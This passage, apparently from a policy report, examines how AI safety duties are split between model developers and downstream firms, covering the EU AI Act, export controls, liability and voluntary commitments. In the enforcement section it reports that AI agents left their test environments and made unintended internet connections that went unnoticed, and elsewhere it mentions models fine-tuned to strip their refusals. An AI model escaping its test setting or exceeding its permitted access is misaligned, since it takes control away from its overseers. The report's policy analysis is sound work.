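| Floor of 0.5 on developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
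| Floors of 0.5 on developer and 1 on downstream firm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, if the developer added no safety, the downstream firm would still add only 0.25 and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. With a safety floor of 0.49, the downstream firm has to reach that level whatever the developer does, so the developer can stop paying for safety and still get its share of the revenue from a fairly safe product. The final product is slightly less safe than it would have been without the rule.

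A floor of 0.40 would reduce safety more, from 0.50 to 0.40. A floor below 0.375 would have no effect, because the developer would earn more by continuing as before.

A floor on the downstream firm can't reduce safety if it is at least as high as the safety level the firms would have reached without it. But a high floor on that firm alone can eliminate its profit, as in the third row, and a real firm might then leave the market. In this example, floors on both firms work best, because safety doubles and both firms earn more than they would without rules.

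The firms couldn't easily get the same result by promising each other to be careful. Once the developer had delivered a safety level of 0.50, the downstream firm would earn most by adding only 0.25, for a total of 0.75. A developer that expected this would provide less safety itself, whereas a legal minimum lets each firm rely on the other.

All of this is theory. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article by one of the paper's authors, acknowledges that the model "is not a measure of any existing law". The model assumes that customers notice safety and pay for it, whereas Cursor's published reasons for choosing Kimi K2.5 were coding skill and efficiency. Its basic version also treats safety as a single quantity that either firm can supply. A downstream firm can put a filter around an AI model, but it can't remove virology papers from the original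 training data. A strict rule might lead a firm that can't do the developer's work to demand a safer AI model instead.

Laufer and colleagues also tried a version in which the firms choose performance as well as safety. They solved it for nearly 50,000 combinations of floors and revenue shares, and weak rules on the downstream firm still backfired in some of them. That makes the result less likely to be a quirk of one example, but real companies may behave differently.

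### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both developers of general-purpose models and companies that build applications. It therefore avoids the most worrying arrangement in the theory, a weak rule that applies only to the downstream firm. The duties on model developers also took effect before many of the rules for high-risk applications.

The EU AI Act calls the developer of a general-purpose model a provider. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a provider must keep technical documentation and tell companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

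This documentation would help a company like Cursor compare base models if it described known weaknesses as well as abilities. But the developer must provide it to the companies that build on the model, so Composer 2's customers would not have learned from this requirement alone that they were using Kimi.

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then:

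- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the risks
- document serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

Several of these duties correspond to failures in the 2025 and 2026 cases. Incident reports could warn other developers if regulators pass the information on quickly.

Open-source models that meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the documentation duties. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which face the strictest rules. Every developer still has to respect copyright and summarise its training data.

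The exemption makes sense for a university group that publishes a small model and has no lawyers. But a start-up building on that model may receive less information than a customer of a closed one, even though it can't ask the model's host to fix a problem. The start-up can test the weights itself, but many small firms won't know what to look for. Asking the university group for a short description of known weaknesses would add little work, and the description would help the start-up more than most of the paperwork that the exemption removes.

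Closed models could also face tougher scrutiny than equally capable open ones. Özcan and colleagues warn against this and suggest that the EU's AI Office, which supervises the Act, develop tests specifically for open-weight models. They want developers to release models in tiers, with wider access only for models that have proved safe enough. International standards could eventually define the tiers, but they take years to write, so national AI safety institutes would have to set the first thresholds.

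The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed it. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open weights are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

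### When a modifier becomes a provider

Changing a model can introduce dangers that its original developer never tested for. The European Commission's guidelines treat whoever modifies a model as a provider in their own right if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

If a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 calculations, a company that fine-tunes it with 10^23 has used about 0.3% of the original amount and a hundredth of the 10^25 needed to reach the threshold. But that could be more than enough to weaken the model's refusals, by accident or on purpose.

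Cursor, by contrast, would be at about nine times the threshold, because its own training of Composer 2 used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot's. The guideline therefore covers a company that invested heavily in better code, but not the people who publish thousands of models with the refusals removed.

There are still good reasons for such a rule. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, and a company can calculate before it starts whether it will become a provider. Most fine-tuning is harmless, and full provider duties would be excessive for a translator who trains a small model on her old translations. A rule based on changes in a model's behaviour would be closer to what regulators care about, but they would first have to agree on which tests to use.

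A lighter duty could cover some of the gap by requiring companies that sell a fine-tuned model to run a standard set of safety tests before and after fine-tuning, and to publish the results. Anonymous uploaders could ignore it, but the tests would show when a legal publisher or hospital supplier had weakened a model's refusals without noticing.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for older models. The Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

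The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A request doesn't mean the company has broken the law, but a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

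Concern soon grew about the agents that had left their test environments, and in early November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

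A duty to report incidents works only if companies also have to monitor their tests well enough to discover them. Anthropic, for example, couldn't report its unintended internet connections during the months when it hadn't noticed them.

Virkkunen said that investigations could follow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported later in November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. It is too early to say whether the Act has made developers more careful, but the first requests show that the AI Office is prepared to use its powers. They went to Chinese companies as well as Western ones.

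In extreme cases the Commission can also withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This is a strong threat against a company that hosts its own model, but a much weaker one against open weights, because an order to stop offering them in Europe wouldn't affect existing copies. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, which could be more useful for open weights, provided it tests the models before release.

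### Export controls on weights

Governments have long required licences to export sensitive technology. They could also require a licence before a developer sends powerful weights abroad or publishes them. This rule would at least apply while the developer still controls the weights.

The US government's attempt to control access to hosted models in June 2026 went badly. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including one in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer.

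The shutdown was temporary. A few weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then published its weights, according to Fast Company Middle East. Foreign users who had lost Fable could then get a capable model without Anthropic's monitoring. The order also affected American customers, although the government did not object to their using the models.

Licensing the release of weights would be easier than licensing individual users, because publishing a model is a single decision by one company. But an American licence would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model such as GLM-5.3. If only American developers needed permission, companies that wanted open weights might use more Chinese models.

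The case for requiring a licence is strongest for models well ahead of anything freely available, as Mythos Preview was in April 2026. Anthropic kept its weights closed without a licence requirement, but a less careful developer might have released them. A narrow rule for such models would not affect most open releases, though officials would have to update it often as other models caught up.

Khawam argues that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Two plausible ones are the data-centre chips needed to run the largest models and the companies that rent out those chips. A cloud company could check its customers' identities before renting them enough chips to run GLM-5.2. Such checks would not affect the small altered models that people run on gaming computers.

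### Making careless developers pay

If a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have a reason to consider other people's losses. In the two-developer example, if the other developer was careful, precautions would then be worth (p + q)L, or 50, because they would prevent harm to both developers. This is far more than their cost of 8, so the developer would have a strong reason to take them.

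Proving who caused the loss is difficult. Kunreuther and Heal mention the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, where forensic experts needed many months to establish which bag had held the bomb and where it came from. AI cases could be harder still. Mercor's contractors, for instance, would have to establish how Trivy, LiteLLM and Mercor itself each contributed to the loss. With subliminal learning, a victim might not even know which other model to investigate.

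Courts have also been reluctant to extend liability indefinitely. Kunreuther and Heal cite an old New York ruling that someone who negligently set fire to a building was liable to its owner, but not to the owners of other buildings the fire reached. A similar limit in AI would let a victim sue its direct supplier but not the developer responsible for the original lapse. The supplier could then try to recover its losses under any contract it had with that developer.

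Moonshot and Cursor had such a relationship through Fireworks AI, but someone who downloads weights from Hugging Face usually has only a licence, which is hard to enforce even against obvious breaches. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models.

Unlimited liability would also be too harsh on the volunteers who maintain free software. They couldn't pay for a break-in at a large bank, and many would stop publishing if they had to. It would be better to seek the money from companies that earn revenue from the software and can afford to check it. Other reasonable targets are rich developers that skipped a basic test and companies that sell models with their refusals deliberately removed. In those cases the victim knows whom to sue, even if proving the harm remains difficult.

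Insurance could help when companies can't pay. But an insurer that covers only one of the two developers in the example has little reason to reward it for protecting the other. An insurer that covered both would expect to pay 92 in claims if neither took precautions, and could avoid this by requiring precautions that cost 16 in total. A cloud company or industry body might arrange such a policy for everyone who uses its services. It would have to inspect its members, because people tend to be less careful when they are insured.

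### Voluntary commitments in the United States

American policy has relied heavily on companies' promises. President Biden's 2023 order set safety standards and reporting duties for advanced AI, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Six months later, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US rules specifically for open-weight models. The government offered voluntary guidance, and the largest developers had written their own safety policies.

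These policies are better than nothing. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more tests under its own policy, though no law required it to. Companies can also revise a policy much faster than a legislature can change a law, which is useful when models' abilities change every few months.

These rules also leave large gaps. Meta's safety framework didn't promise a public assessment of its models, and Meta released Llama 4 without one. In May 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with biological or other weapons, and released it with stricter protections. The same month, DeepSeek released an update of R1 that had few restrictions and scored higher than Opus 4 on some general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't show that R1 was equally dangerous, but a user could avoid Anthropic's protections by choosing R1 instead. Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises also depend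 on what their competitors do.

An agreement among developers could work if enough of them joined. *Modeling Interdependent Risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) studies how a small group can tip everyone else into taking precautions. Suppose ten developers have the same costs and risks as the two in the earlier example. If each lapse can reach only one other developer, as with the airlines, five committed developers are enough to make precautions worthwhile for the other five. If each lapse can reach everyone, as in the computer network, nine have to commit before precautions are worthwhile for the tenth. In that case, one company's refusal to join could make the others reconsider.

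Members can pressure such a company. In the airline example, an association could require its members to refuse transferred bags from airlines that don't screen. AI developers could refuse to hire a testing firm that hadn't isolated its network, or to install software from maintainers who ignored security reports. Narrow conditions like these have an obvious safety purpose, but broader agreements about whom to do business with could raise antitrust problems, and large developers might use them to exclude smaller rivals.

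A promise is also hard to trust if outsiders can't check it. Özcan and colleagues argue that, without transparency and common standards, nobody can verify whether companies follow their safety policies or whether the policies work. Independent testers could provide some of the evidence if they had enough access, which a law could require developers to give.

A bill introduced in September 2026 by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would go beyond promises by creating a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The EU's limit of 3% of annual turnover would allow a fine of $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. A single violation under the bill would have to last 1,200 days to cost as much, although several violations would add up faster.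 Whether either penalty is large enough to deter developers depends on how much they can gain by releasing a model early and how likely they are to be caught.
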